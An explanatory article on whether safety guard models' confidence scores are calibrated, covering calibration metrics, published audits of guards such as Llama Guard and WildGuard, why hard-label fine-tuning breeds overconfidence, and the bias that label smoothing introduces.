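# Can soft training labels make a safety classifier's confidence trustworthy?

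## What does it mean for a guard model's confidence to be calibrated?

A guard model is a classifier that labels the text going into or coming out of an AI system as safe or unsafe. Most guard models are language models fine-tuned on labelled examples. When the guard labels a message unsafe, the application can refuse the request, withhold the reply or send the exchange to a person. The guard bases each label on a probability that the message is unsafe, which operators also use to set thresholds and choose cases for a second look. This works only if the guard is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 really are unsafe. Many guard models are not calibrated. Developers could try to fix this by training the guard on soft labels, which record uncertainty, or by rescaling the finished model's scores without changing its training.

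### From a verdict to a probability

In prompt classification, a guard model labels the user's message. In response classification, it labels the chatbot's reply, with the user's message as context. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's guard of that name, gives the example of a user who asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that gives an unsafe answer, suggesting the user steal one from a zoo. A single model handles both tasks, and only the instruction changes.

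Llama Guard's output begins with one token (a word or piece of a word), either "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories of harm. Before a language model emits a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn these logits into a probability by keeping only the two that belong to the label tokens and renormalising over them:

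$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Suppose the logit is 4.0 for "unsafe" and 2.6 for "safe". Then the probability of "unsafe" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 13.5), or about 0.80. This probability depends only on the difference between the logits, here 1.4. The verdict is "unsafe", and the guard's confidence, meaning the probability of the label it predicts, is 0.80. Swapping the two logits would lower the probability of "unsafe" to 0.20 and change the verdict to "safe", again with a confidence of 0.80.

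Strictly speaking, this score is a probability about the next word. The formula does not tie it to how often such messages turn out to be harmful; only training can do that. The formula also ignores the probability the model gave to other tokens. If "safe" and "unsafe" together hold 90% of the total, the score of 0.80 corresponds to a probability of 0.72 for the token "unsafe". The score also depends on how the instruction is worded. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tested seven general models that accept images and text, prompting them to act as safety classifiers without fine-tuning. It reworded the instruction in 15 ways that kept the task the same. The unsafe score for the same input varied across wordings with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and the benchmark.

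Other guards use different labels or compute the probability differently. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a family of guards from Google that compute it from the tokens "Yes" and "No". The method allows for two adjustable constants, one that rescales the scores and one that pulls the result towards 0.5. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a third label, "controversial". The guard in *Safety Reconstructed*, by Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), has no verdict token. It estimates how likely the text itself is under each label and computes the probability from the difference. A claim about calibration therefore applies to a model together with the method used to get a probability from it.

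A calibrated probability lets an operator choose the balance between missed harm and false alarms, which a bare verdict leaves wherever the developer set it. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the rule that the best threshold is the weight given to a false alarm divided by the combined weight of a false alarm and a miss. A homework helper for children might treat a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and should then block everything above 0.1. A tool for crime novelists might treat a wrongful block as four times as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at 0.8. If the scores are miscalibrated, the rule no longer holds, and the operator has to search for a threshold on labelled data and repeat the search whenever the weights change. An operator can also use the probability to decide when to hand a case to a person. *On Calibration of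 Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. A guard that is confidently wrong gives no such signal, and *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) identifies harmful content that passes with a high confidence score as one of the dangers.

### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition that, among all predictions with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct:

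$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

If a guard model's confidence is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so we can't confirm or refute it from a single prediction. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of the forecasts put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%. It rained after eight of those, or 53%, so they were a little low.

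A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points fall along the diagonal if the classifier is calibrated and below it if the classifier is overconfident. The standard plot does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may reflect only a few predictions.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of examples in it.

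$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *M* the number of bins and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| the number of predictions in bin *m*. The ten predictions below are invented.

| Message | Unsafe score | Verdict | Confidence | True label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | unsafe | 0.98 | unsafe | yes |
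| 2 | 0.96 | unsafe | 0.96 | unsafe | yes |
| 3 | 0.94 | unsafe | 0.94 | safe | no |
| 4 | 0.92 | unsafe | 0.92 | unsafe | yes |
| 5 | 0.70 | unsafe | 0.70 | unsafe | yes |
| 6 | 0.60 | unsafe | 0.60 | safe | no |
| 7 | 0.35 | safe | 0.65 | safe | yes |
| 8 | 0.25 | safe | 0.75 | unsafe | no |
| 9 | 0.05 | safe | 0.95 | safe | yes |
| 10 | 0.05 | safe | 0.95 | unsafe | no |

We can split the ten messages into two bins at a confidence of 0.8. The lower bin holds messages 5 to 8. Their average confidence is 0.675 and two of the four verdicts are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.175. The upper bin holds the other six messages, with an average confidence of 0.95 and four correct verdicts, so the gap is 0.283. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.175 + 0.6 × 0.283 = 0.24. On average, this guard's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 24 percentage points.

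ECE depends on choices that readers rarely see. Changing the number of bins can change it a good deal, and errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. The result also depends on whether the bins sort predictions by confidence, as Liu and colleagues do for guard models, or by unsafe score. For example, a guard might issue 100 "unsafe" and 100 "safe" verdicts, all with confidence 0.9, and get 80 of the "unsafe" verdicts and all of the "safe" ones right. Overall accuracy is 90%, so the ECE based on confidence is zero. But only 80% of the messages with an unsafe score of 0.9 are unsafe, and none of those with a score of 0.1 are, so the ECE based on unsafe score is 0.10. The second calculation is the relevant one for an operator who sets a threshold on the unsafe score. ECE also requires one correct label per message, which is a problem when annotators disagree, and because it pools all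 traffic, errors on a rare kind of attack barely change it.

Two other measures, the Brier score and log loss, don't use bins. For a yes-or-no prediction, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the unsafe score and the true label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). Brier's original version adds up both classes and is twice as large, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. Log loss, also called negative log likelihood or cross-entropy, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the classifier gave to the true label. Confident errors can raise it without limit, because −ln(*p*) is 3.0 when *p* is 0.05, 9.2 when *p* is 0.0001, and keeps growing as *p* approaches 0.

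For the ten messages, the invented guard has a Brier score of 0.29 and a log loss of 0.91. Messages 3 and 10, the two confident mistakes, account for almost two thirds of the log loss. Six of the ten messages are unsafe, so a classifier that returned 0.6 every time would have a Brier score of 0.24 and a log loss of 0.67. By both measures, the invented guard's probabilities are worse than that constant prediction, which ignores what the messages say.

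Both measures are strictly proper, meaning that their expected value is lowest only when the stated probability equals the true one. If 70% of some kind of message is unsafe, a score of 0.7 gives the best result in the long run. ECE lacks this property, since a classifier with no skill can also achieve the lowest possible ECE.

### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well the scores rank unsafe cases above safe ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. A classifier can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

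Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are unsafe. One guard outputs 0.51 for every unsafe message and 0.49 for every safe one, an example adapted from *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023). Its AUROC is 1 and it classifies every message correctly. But its confidence is always 0.51 while its accuracy is 100%, so its ECE is 0.49. Another guard outputs 0.05 for every message, which is the prevalence, the share of messages that are unsafe. It labels every message safe with confidence 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, and it catches none of the unsafe messages.

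The Brier score is not enough by itself either. The guard with perfect ranking gets 0.24, while the constant guard gets 0.0475, following the formula *q*(1 − *q*) that *PredictaBoard* (2025) gives for a predictor that always returns the prevalence *q*. The constant guard is useless, but it scores about five times better, mostly because unsafe messages are rare. It helps to split the score. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that any proper loss is the sum of a calibration error, which the best possible remapping of the scores would remove, and a refinement error, which would remain. For the guard with perfect ranking, the whole 0.24 is calibration error, and replacing 0.51 with 1 and 0.49 with 0 removes it. The constant guard's 0.0475 is all refinement error, which no remapping can reduce because the guard's output carries no information about the message.

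This also happens with real data. When Weng and colleagues averaged their models' scores over the 15 wordings, the mean ECE on one image benchmark was 0.109. A constant score of 0.403, the share of unsafe items in the training data, would have had an ECE of no more than about 0.02, because a constant's ECE is its distance from the unsafe rate in the test data. Yet the constant has an AUROC of only 0.5, while the models' averaged scores had a mean AUROC of 0.731. An ECE reported without a measure of discrimination is therefore weak evidence of whether a guard is any good.

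### Selective classification

Many operators want the guard to decide the clear cases and send the rest to a reviewer or a stronger model, which does not require every probability to be exact. This is called selective classification. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) describes it with two quantities: coverage, the share of predictions the system accepts, and selective risk, the error rate among those it accepts. Varying the confidence threshold traces a risk-coverage curve. In the table above, a threshold of 0.96 accepts two verdicts, both correct, so coverage is 20% and risk is zero. At 0.95, coverage rises to 40% and risk to 25%, and at 0.92 they are 60% and 33%. With no threshold, the guard decides every case and is wrong 40% of the time.

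Selective classification depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving all the logits in the example lowers a confidence of 0.98 to 0.875 and one of 0.60 to 0.55, but the verdicts stay in the same order and the curve does not change. Calibration and selective classification are therefore separate tasks, and an intervention can improve one and damage the other. Selective classification requires correct verdicts to have higher confidence than wrong ones. This is not quite the ranking that AUROC measures in the previous section, where unsafe messages had to score above safe ones.

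### Hard and soft labels

Training usually minimises log loss against a target. If the target probability of "unsafe" is *t* and the guard's output is *p*, the loss on one example is

$$-\,t \ln p \;-\; (1 - t)\ln(1 - p)$$

and it is lowest at *p* = *t*. A hard label sets *t* to 1 or 0. The loss then keeps falling as the logits move apart, and no finite logits reach the target. A soft label spreads the probability over both classes. With *t* = 2/3 the best output is 2/3, which takes a difference of just 0.69 between the logits.

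Guard developers commonly use hard labels, even where people disagreed. For *ShieldGemma*, three raters judged each example and the majority decided the label, so a two-to-one vote produced the same target as a unanimous one. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) labels each token of a response 0 or 1 and leaves contested responses out of the loss. Disagreement can also be lost in test data. For example, Inan and colleagues evaluated Llama Guard on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real conversations labeled by majority vote.

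Soft labels can come from a fixed rule, from people or from models. Label smoothing uses a fixed rule that spreads a set share of the probability equally across all classes. With a share of 0.1 and two classes, every "unsafe" example gets a target of 0.95, however blatant or doubtful it is. Annotators' votes give a target that varies with the message; for example, two "unsafe" votes out of three become 0.67. Models can also produce graded targets. *ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard to predict, from an unfinished reply, the estimated probability that the complete reply will be unsafe. In each case, the loss pulls the guard's output towards the target, so the output can become an accurate probability only to the extent that the target is one.

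## How overconfident are released guard models, and why?

Six of the nine guard models that Liu and colleagues audited in 2024 were overconfident, and even the best had an average gap of more than 11 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Audits from 2026 found that most of the newer guards they tested were also miscalibrated, though the figures depend heavily on the test data. The usual explanation starts with training on hard labels, where the loss keeps falling as confidence rises, even after the verdicts have stopped improving.

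### Nine guards on ordinary benchmarks

The nine guards were three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, two Aegis guards from NVIDIA, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, MD-Judge, and two classifiers that the HarmBench project built to judge whether an attack on a chatbot has succeeded. All nine can label replies, and six can also label prompts. Liu and colleagues tested them on seven datasets of prompts and four of replies. They also used a twelfth dataset, made of jailbreak attempts, on which the scores for prompts were even further off. Because each guard has its own list of harm categories, they compared only the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe". They grouped these verdicts into 15 bins by confidence.

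The table gives each guard's average ECE on the ordinary datasets, with its lowest and highest result on any one dataset in brackets.

| Guard | ECE on prompts | ECE on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 (0.090–0.681) | 0.227 (0.142–0.291) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 (0.122–0.347) | 0.232 (0.128–0.299) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 (0.076–0.334) | 0.240 (0.111–0.323) |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.227 (0.080–0.505) | 0.261 (0.181–0.309) |
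| Aegis Permissive | 0.220 (0.082–0.594) | 0.194 (0.152–0.256) |
| WildGuard | 0.144 (0.044–0.338) | 0.188 (0.128–0.233) |
| HarmBench (Llama) | – | 0.280 (0.151–0.525) |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | – | 0.178 (0.131–0.256) |
| MD-Judge | – | 0.114 (0.077–0.177) |

WildGuard has the lowest average calibration error on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge has the lowest on replies, 11.4%. The range across datasets matters more to an operator than the average, because a threshold that works on one kind of traffic may be badly wrong on another. WildGuard's confidence was off by 4 points on one set of prompts and by 34 on another.

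On the prompts of WildGuardMix, a benchmark with 1,725 examples, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence between 0.9 and 1. Liu and colleagues count Llama Guard 2 as overconfident, but not MD-Judge or the two Aegis guards, even though the Aegis guards have about the same average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts as Llama Guard 2. A high ECE does not establish overconfidence, because ECE also rises when a guard is less confident than it should be.

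Overconfidence alone cannot push the ECE above the error rate, because confidence cannot exceed 1, so an ECE higher than the error rate implies some underconfidence. Llama Guard 3 missed one of the 100 harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests but had an ECE of 0.076. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 0.066 of that ECE must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. The original Llama Guard missed 13 prompts and had an ECE of 0.326, so underconfidence explains more than half of it. Datasets with only harmful prompts are also an odd test of calibration, because a guard that called everything unsafe with full confidence would have an ECE of zero. The original Llama Guard and both Aegis guards had their worst results on the HarmBench prompts, which are also all harmful.

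On datasets with both safe and unsafe prompts, the Llama Guard models mostly err by labelling unsafe prompts as safe. On WildGuardMix, the original Llama Guard missed 61% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones, while Llama Guard 3 missed 35% and wrongly flagged 4%. Many of the confident mistakes are therefore harmful prompts that the models let through, and sending only low-confidence cases to a reviewer would not catch them. On the HarmBench replies, however, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 35% of the safe replies and missed only 4% of the unsafe ones.

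### Scores that do not depend on the content

Liu and colleagues also tested how the guards score two prompts with almost no content: a single space and the word "unsafe". Neither is harmful, so a good guard should call both safe.

| Guard | Probability of "safe" for a space | Probability of "safe" for the word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.755 | 0.182 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.989 | 0.835 |
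| Llama Guard 3 | 0.905 | 0.531 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.294 | 0.095 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.531 | 0.165 |
| WildGuard | 0.995 | 0.920 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that one word without context can make many guards confidently predict "unsafe". Their figures support this for the original Llama Guard and Aegis Permissive, whose verdicts flipped, but the scores of WildGuard and Llama Guard 2 hardly changed. Aegis Defensive gave even a blank message a 71% chance of being unsafe. Part of such a guard's score reflects a bias from its instruction and training, regardless of what the user wrote.

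The second test had the models classify replies, a task in which the prompt should serve only as context. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuardMix, replaced every reply with a space, and had the three Llama Guard models classify it. The average probability of "safe" was about 0.63 for all three models with safe prompts, but with unsafe prompts it fell to 0.29 for the original model, 0.215 for Llama Guard 2 and 0.164 for Llama Guard 3. Since every reply was the same, the prompt alone produced the difference.

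An unsafe prompt makes several guards more likely to call a safe reply unsafe, and this happens with real replies, not only with a single space. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe reply to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, in 250 pairs, and compared how often each guard called the reply unsafe. With the unsafe prompt, that share rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3, 14 for Granite Guardian (IBM's guard) and 13 for Llama Guard 4. It did not rise for ShieldGemma, and it rose by less than half a point for NVIDIA's NemoGuard. These two guards use separate instructions for prompts and replies, which seems to be a simple way to avoid the problem.

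This matters for calibration because a refusal is the most common safe reply to a harmful prompt. If a guard's score depends mainly on the prompt, it can label a polite refusal unsafe with near-total confidence.

### Newer guards

Lek and colleagues published the widest recent comparison along with their own guard, LLaDA-Guard. They tested 13 guards on three datasets of prompts, three of prompts with replies, and PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The table gives averages over the seven datasets, except in the last column, which shows the lowest and highest ECE on any single dataset.

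| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | ECE range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 | 0.02–0.27 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 | 0.02–0.24 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.35 | 0.02–0.29 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.40 | 0.03–0.21 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.50 | 0.03–0.30 |
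| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 | 0.03–0.27 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 | 0.03–0.27 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.49 | 0.03–0.27 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.51 | 0.04–0.36 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.52 | 0.03–0.34 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.198 | 0.183 | 0.64 | 0.06–0.42 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.258 | 0.207 | 0.63 | 0.03–0.65 |

Newer or larger guards are not reliably better calibrated. Llama Guard 4 does worse than Llama Guard 3 on all three measures. In the Qwen3Guard family, ECE falls slightly with size, but among the ShieldGemma models the mid-sized one does best. Guards that rank cases well are not always well calibrated either. The 8B Qwen3Guard ranks unsafe cases above safe ones better than any other guard in the comparison, but its ECE is only eighth best.

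Llama Guard 4 has an unusually high log loss, more than twice the 0.69 that a guard would get by always answering 0.5. Its Brier score is half the 0.25 that such a guard would get, though, so most of its verdicts must be right. The high log loss comes from mistakes made with extreme confidence. If 13% of its verdicts were wrong and accounted for nearly all of the loss, the average log loss on those mistakes would be about 13, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of roughly two in a million. This barely affects ECE, which treats a mistake at confidence 0.99 almost the same as one at 0.999998.

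The order in the table also depends on which datasets are averaged. PHTest has no unsafe prompts, so guards that are quick to flag do worse on it. Without it, WildGuard's average ECE falls to 0.088 and Llama Guard 3's rises to 0.098, so the two swap places. PHTest contains another case of underconfidence. ShieldGemma 27B labelled 98% of its prompts correctly but had an ECE of 0.12, and underconfidence accounts for at least 0.10 of that. LLaDA-Guard comes first with or without PHTest, but it is the only guard in the table that its own developers tested.

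Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested four guards on six benchmarks with about 200 items each, half of them harmful. ECE was 0.076 for Aegis, 0.092 for WildGuard, 0.155 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.178 for ShieldGemma 9B. Aegis and WildGuard had each trained on data related to one of the benchmarks, so their results should be discounted somewhat. Without such overlaps, the four guards averaged 0.13. Six general-purpose language models, given the same task without special training, averaged 0.205. The guards were therefore better calibrated than the general models, but still well short of calibrated. These figures aren't comparable with those of Lek and colleagues, because the datasets and the share of harmful items differ.

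Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can make their confidence scores useless. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports that 99.8% of the verdict probabilities from a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard for images and text were practically 0 or 1. This is probably because the reasoning already contains a conclusion by the time the model writes the verdict. The probability of the verdict token then measures whether the verdict matches the reasoning, which it nearly always does. An operator cannot set a useful threshold on such a score. With false alarms limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful cases it catches). Generating the reasoning several times and counting the verdicts would not help much, because two independent runs on the same text agreed 97.5% of the time. Na's own guard,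 which gives a verdict in one step without reasoning, had an ECE of 0.043.

*ProbGuard* also compares guards by ECE, but it scores the openings of replies against an estimated risk, so its figures measure something else.

Overconfidence can also be tested without safety labels, because a guard that is almost certain about a sentence should be almost certain about a paraphrase of it. In one example from *Guarding the Meaning*, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Across the six guards tested, fewer than 1% of confident "safe" verdicts had a paraphrase that changed the verdict, but confident "unsafe" verdicts were much less stable. Of the replies that the 8B Llama Guard 3 scored as at least 75% likely to be unsafe, half had a paraphrase that it scored as safe. For the other five guards,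 the share ranged from 36% to 75%. These rates probably overstate the problem, because one flip among several paraphrases was enough to count and a small language model had checked that the meaning was the same. Even so, a good part of the guards' confidence seems to come from surface wording.

### Why hard labels lead to overconfidence

The usual training loss does not, in principle, favour overconfidence. Log loss is strictly proper, so the guard that minimises it with unlimited data is calibrated, even if every label is 0 or 1.

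The gradient shows how hard labels can produce an intermediate probability. Let *z* be the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe", *p* the resulting probability of "unsafe", and *y* the label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Then the slope of the loss *L* on one example is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - y$$

During training, an "unsafe" label pushes *z* up with a force of 1 − *p*, and a "safe" label pushes it down with a force of *p*. Suppose 70% of a certain kind of message is unsafe, and the guard cannot tell the unsafe cases from the safe ones. At *p* = 0.7, for every 100 such messages, 70 labels push *z* up with a force of 0.3 each and 30 push it down with a force of 0.7 each. Both totals are 21, so the score stays at 0.7.

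With a finite training set, this balance can break down. A guard with billions of parameters can tell the 100 messages apart by details unrelated to harm, such as a name or a spelling mistake. It can then raise the scores of the 70 and lower the scores of the 30 separately. Once every training example is on the correct side, making the logits larger always lowers the loss on the whole training set, just as it does for a single hard label.

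The same guard still makes mistakes on new messages. The next table shows a hypothetical guard that classifies all its training examples and 90% of new messages correctly. To keep the arithmetic simple, the gap between its two logits is the same size for every message, and training only increases that gap.

| Difference between logits | Confidence | Push per training example | Training loss | Accuracy on new messages | ECE on new messages | Log loss on new messages |
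|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.313 | 0.90 | 0.169 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.90 | 0.082 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

The guard starts out underconfident, becomes perfectly calibrated at a difference of 2.2, and then becomes overconfident. The training loss falls from row to row, but the log loss on new messages is lowest in the second row and more than doubles by the last. Accuracy never changes, so a developer who watches only accuracy would see no harm in training longer. In the last row, the ECE is close to its maximum, which is the error rate of 0.10, and the log loss is above 0.69, the value for a guard that always answers 0.5. Llama Guard 4's log loss is also above 0.69.

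The third column shows that the push on each example shrinks as confidence grows, which limits overconfidence in practice. If every step moved the difference in proportion to that push, getting from 0 to 8 would take about 50 times as many steps as getting from 0 to 4. Short training runs therefore limit confidence, as do penalties on large weights. Optimisers that scale up small gradients, including the widely used Adam family, weaken the effect of the shrinking push.

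Guo and colleagues described the pattern in 2017 for image classifiers. Their networks began to overfit the log loss while accuracy on new images was still improving, so their probabilities got worse as their accuracy rose. Those networks started from random weights, whereas a guard usually starts from a language model already trained on a large amount of text.

### What fine-tuning a language model adds

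Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this difference directly in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, using science questions instead of safety labels. They sorted the questions by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on various mixtures of both kinds. On questions it could already answer, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, much as in the invented example. On questions that were new to it, accuracy and confidence rose together. Training sets with more familiar questions generally led to worse calibration, and there was some harm even when only a fifth of the questions were familiar. By the end of training, the model trained on familiar questions averaged over 85% confidence on both its right and its wrong answers.

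This may also apply to guards, though nobody seems to have tested it on one. A language model that has read much of the web can probably recognise a death threat or a racial slur before anyone trains it as a guard, and blatant cases like these may make up much of a safety dataset. If so, much of the fine-tuning would do little except raise the model's confidence. Removing familiar examples from the training data may not reliably help. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the familiar questions, calibration improved on one dataset and got worse on another.

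The starting model may already be overconfident. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared open language models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, the tuned versions were visibly more overconfident than the originals, whichever tuning data their developers had used. The amount varies, however. When Huang and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B themselves with ordinary hard targets, its ECE on MMLU was 0.113 after one public dataset and 0.038 after another, with nearly the same accuracy. Gemma 2 2B ended up near 0.35 with each of three datasets.

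The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features more alike, which raises a mathematical upper limit on calibration error for unfamiliar data. A higher limit allows worse calibration but doesn't prove that it will occur, and the result assumes that every pair of features follows a normal distribution. The measurements are stronger evidence than the theory, but they come from exam questions, so they show only that a guard built on an instruction-tuned model may inherit overconfidence.

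Hu found that guards were better calibrated than general models that had not been trained on hard safety labels. We would expect the opposite if that training were the main source of overconfidence. Hu did not test each guard against the model it came from, so this is not a matched comparison. Still, the result is consistent with the general model already being overconfident about safety questions and the safety training correcting many of its mistakes.

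### Disputed labels and different policies

Some of the measured overconfidence comes from differences in policy rather than from training. ShieldGemma 9B missed half of the harmful items in Hu's benchmarks, largely because its policy covers only four types of harm. A confident "safe" from such a guard can be correct under its own policy but count as a confident mistake under the benchmark's. Liu and colleagues left ShieldGemma out of their audit because it checks one policy at a time and the policies did not match their datasets. The guards they included also have differing policies, so the audit's figures combine overconfidence with disagreement about what counts as harmful.

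Benchmark labels can also be wrong or debatable. Hu had two language models from different companies relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. Both models agreed closely with the published labels on five of the benchmarks. On Aegis, their kappas with the labels were only 0.68 and 0.61, although their kappa with each other was 0.91. Among the prompt datasets in the audit by Liu and colleagues, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 had their highest ECE on Aegis. Part of that error may come from the labels, though 25 items are too few to be sure.

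Training on majority votes also pushes a guard's confidence toward the extremes. Suppose each rater has a two-thirds chance of calling a certain kind of message unsafe. A majority of three raters will then call it unsafe 74% of the time, and a majority of a very large panel will nearly always do so. Even with unlimited data, a guard trained on these labels learns the probability that a majority would call the message unsafe, which is more extreme than the share of people who would. An audit that uses majority labels cannot detect this, because its labels are distorted in the same way.

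### Hard labels do not always do the same damage

LLaDA-Guard and Na's guard were both trained on hard labels and have comparatively low calibration error. LLaDA-Guard has no verdict token, and its training includes a second objective that rewards modelling the text itself. Lek and colleagues compared its scoring method with an ordinary verdict token from the same trained model, but they reported only ranking and classification accuracy, not calibration error. It is therefore unclear whether LLaDA-Guard's lower calibration error comes from the scoring method, the underlying model or the training set of 40,000 examples.

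Na's guard compares a message with a few learned examples of safe and harmful content, and its design keeps the two logits within 10 of each other. This limit is loose, since a difference of 10 already gives a confidence of 0.99995, and Na does not attribute the guard's calibration to the design. Neither developer trained a second version on soft labels, so these guards show that a model trained on hard labels can be fairly well calibrated, but not how much soft labels would have helped.

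## Does label smoothing make a classifier's confidence more trustworthy?

Label smoothing usually lowers the calibration error of an overconfident classifier, in image recognition and in fine-tuned language models. But in a binary classifier it pulls every score towards 0.5, which matters most when harm is rare, and it can make confidence less useful for identifying wrong verdicts. The evidence comes from tests on photographs, exam questions, film reviews and customer records. None of the tests used guard models, so the conclusions about guards rest partly on arithmetic.

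### The bias in the smoothed target

If label smoothing spreads a share ε of the probability over *K* classes and the label is *y*, the target for class *k* is

$$t_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[k=y] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. A common choice for ε is 0.1, which is also the setting in the benchmark of *probly* (2026). With two classes, the target for "unsafe" is then 0.95 on an unsafe example and 0.05 on a safe one, and training minimises log loss against these targets.

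What score should the guard learn? Take a kind of message of which a share *p* is really unsafe. The unsafe ones have a target of 1 − ε/2 and the rest have a target of ε/2. Log loss is lowest when the guard's score *q* equals the average target, which is

$$q = p\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right) + (1-p)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

So even with unlimited data the guard learns *q* instead of *p*. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) explains that smoothing has the same effect, on average, as flipping labels at random. With two classes and ε = 0.1, this is equivalent to flipping one label in twenty.

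| True probability of "unsafe" | Ideal score with ε = 0.1 | Score divided by true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.051 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 0.059 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.140 | 1.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.860 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.95 |

The error never exceeds five percentage points, but that is large for rare harms, because a message with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsafe gets a score of about one in twenty. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are unsafe. A calibrated guard's scores would add up to about 100. If the guard has learned the smoothed targets perfectly, its scores add up to 0.9 × 100 + 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,090, however the risk is distributed among the messages.

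Smoothing also changes what a threshold blocks. The homework helper from the first section should block every message with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. With smoothed scores, a threshold of 0.1 blocks every message with more than a 5.6% chance. An operator who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should set the threshold at 0.01, but with smoothed scores this would block every message, because no ideal score falls below 0.05.

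### Removing the bias

The map from *p* to *q* is a straight line, so an operator who knows ε can invert it:

$$p = \frac{q - \varepsilon/2}{1-\varepsilon}$$

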